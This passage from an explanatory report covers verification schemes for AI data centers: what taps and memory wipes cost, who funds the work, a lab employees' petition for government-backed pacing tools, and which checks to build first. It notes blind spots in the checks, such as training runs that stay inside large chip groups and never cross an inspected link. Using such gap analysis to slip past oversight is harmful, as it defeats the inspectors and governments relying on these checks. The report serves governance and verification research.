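| Taps on links to storage | 0.3–0.5% | $28–47 million | $140–230 |
| Taps on optical links between AI chips | 0.2–1.5% | $19–140 million | $93–700 |
| Hard drives for one year of outside traffic | About 0.5% | €45 million | €225 |

All four together would cost about 1 to 2.5 percent of the site's price, which is above the ideal but well below the upper limit. Using only the outside taps and the hard drives would cost about 0.5 percent, nearly all of it for storage.

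Lost working time could cost much more than the equipment. Amodo estimates that wiping the memory of one tray, without its disks, takes 43 minutes. If the whole site stopped for that long each week, it would lose capacity worth about $40 million of the purchase price. Wiping the disks too could take a full day each week and raise that loss to $1.3 billion, which exceeds even the 10 percent limit.

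Tap failures could also add to the cost. By Cankaya's figures, a pod could earn about $100,000 a day, so if faulty taps cut off nine pods for one day, the lost revenue would exceed the cost of all the outside taps.

These sums leave out guards, inspectors, shielding, the audit room and the cost of developing the system. The two pilots could replace some of the guesses with measured costs. The published figures for mechanisms inside the chip are even less complete. For example, embedded security blocks would take up only a small area, but that area is a poor indicator of what it would cost to redesign and test the chip.

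### Who is paying, and what developers asked for

Much of the visible support comes from nonprofits and philanthropic funders. In May 2026 the research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss verification. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes the event and lists sources of support. The organizers offered small, fast research grants. The funder Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people who wanted to start or join organizations working on verification. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, offered $10,000 for each winning proposal and help finding money and staff to carry it out.

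Amodo, Lucid and the research institute RAND were hiring people to build prototypes. In its job advertisement, *AI Verification*, Amodo Design says it is looking for hardware engineers, software engineers and governance researchers. The company says it wants to make sure the technology gets built, even if other firms produce the final systems. Cankaya blames slow progress partly on a shortage of people and partly on the lack of a shared plan.

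On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI developers asked the US government to get involved. More than 1,200 signed the appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). A week later the total had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), a statement from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office announcing his endorsement.

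The open letter quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* warns that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the systems. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

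The request specifies no budget, deadline or technology, and Fortune (2026) called its wording careful and slightly vague. It came from employees, not from the companies. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's researchers had helped shape it, and Axios reported that he had discussed building such tools with the White House.

Amodo responded by asking companies and governments which claims they most wanted to verify. Their answers affect what engineers should build, because some tools can check many rules and others only one.

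### What to build first

Researchers at the May workshop paid particular attention to proving which model a data center is running. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Customers could confirm they were getting the model outsiders had tested, and developers could detect tampering by their own staff. Proving how much compute went into training would come later.

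Cankaya also recommends starting with inference, with a small pilot built from off-the-shelf parts. Taps on outside links would come first, then taps on links to storage, which could show when a site loaded a model or saved a checkpoint. Links between AI chips, the hardest to tap, would come last.

This order makes sense for engineers, but it postpones the checks that matter most for limiting training. A site can prove that it ran an approved model without proving that it ran nothing else. Commercial customers may pay for the first kind of proof, but they have little reason to pay for guards, rival audit computers or test attacks by intelligence agencies. Governments would probably have to fund these, along with most of the work that Amodo rates as not on track.

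Changes in data-center design could make the later steps harder. NVIDIA's current racks link 72 chips by copper cable, and Cankaya expects a 576-chip version. As these groups grow, more traffic stays on cables that simple optical taps can't read. Google already links more than 9,000 of its chips in some groups. A frontier training run could fit entirely inside one of these and send nothing past a tap placed between groups, so inspectors would have to rely on the links to storage and to the outside.
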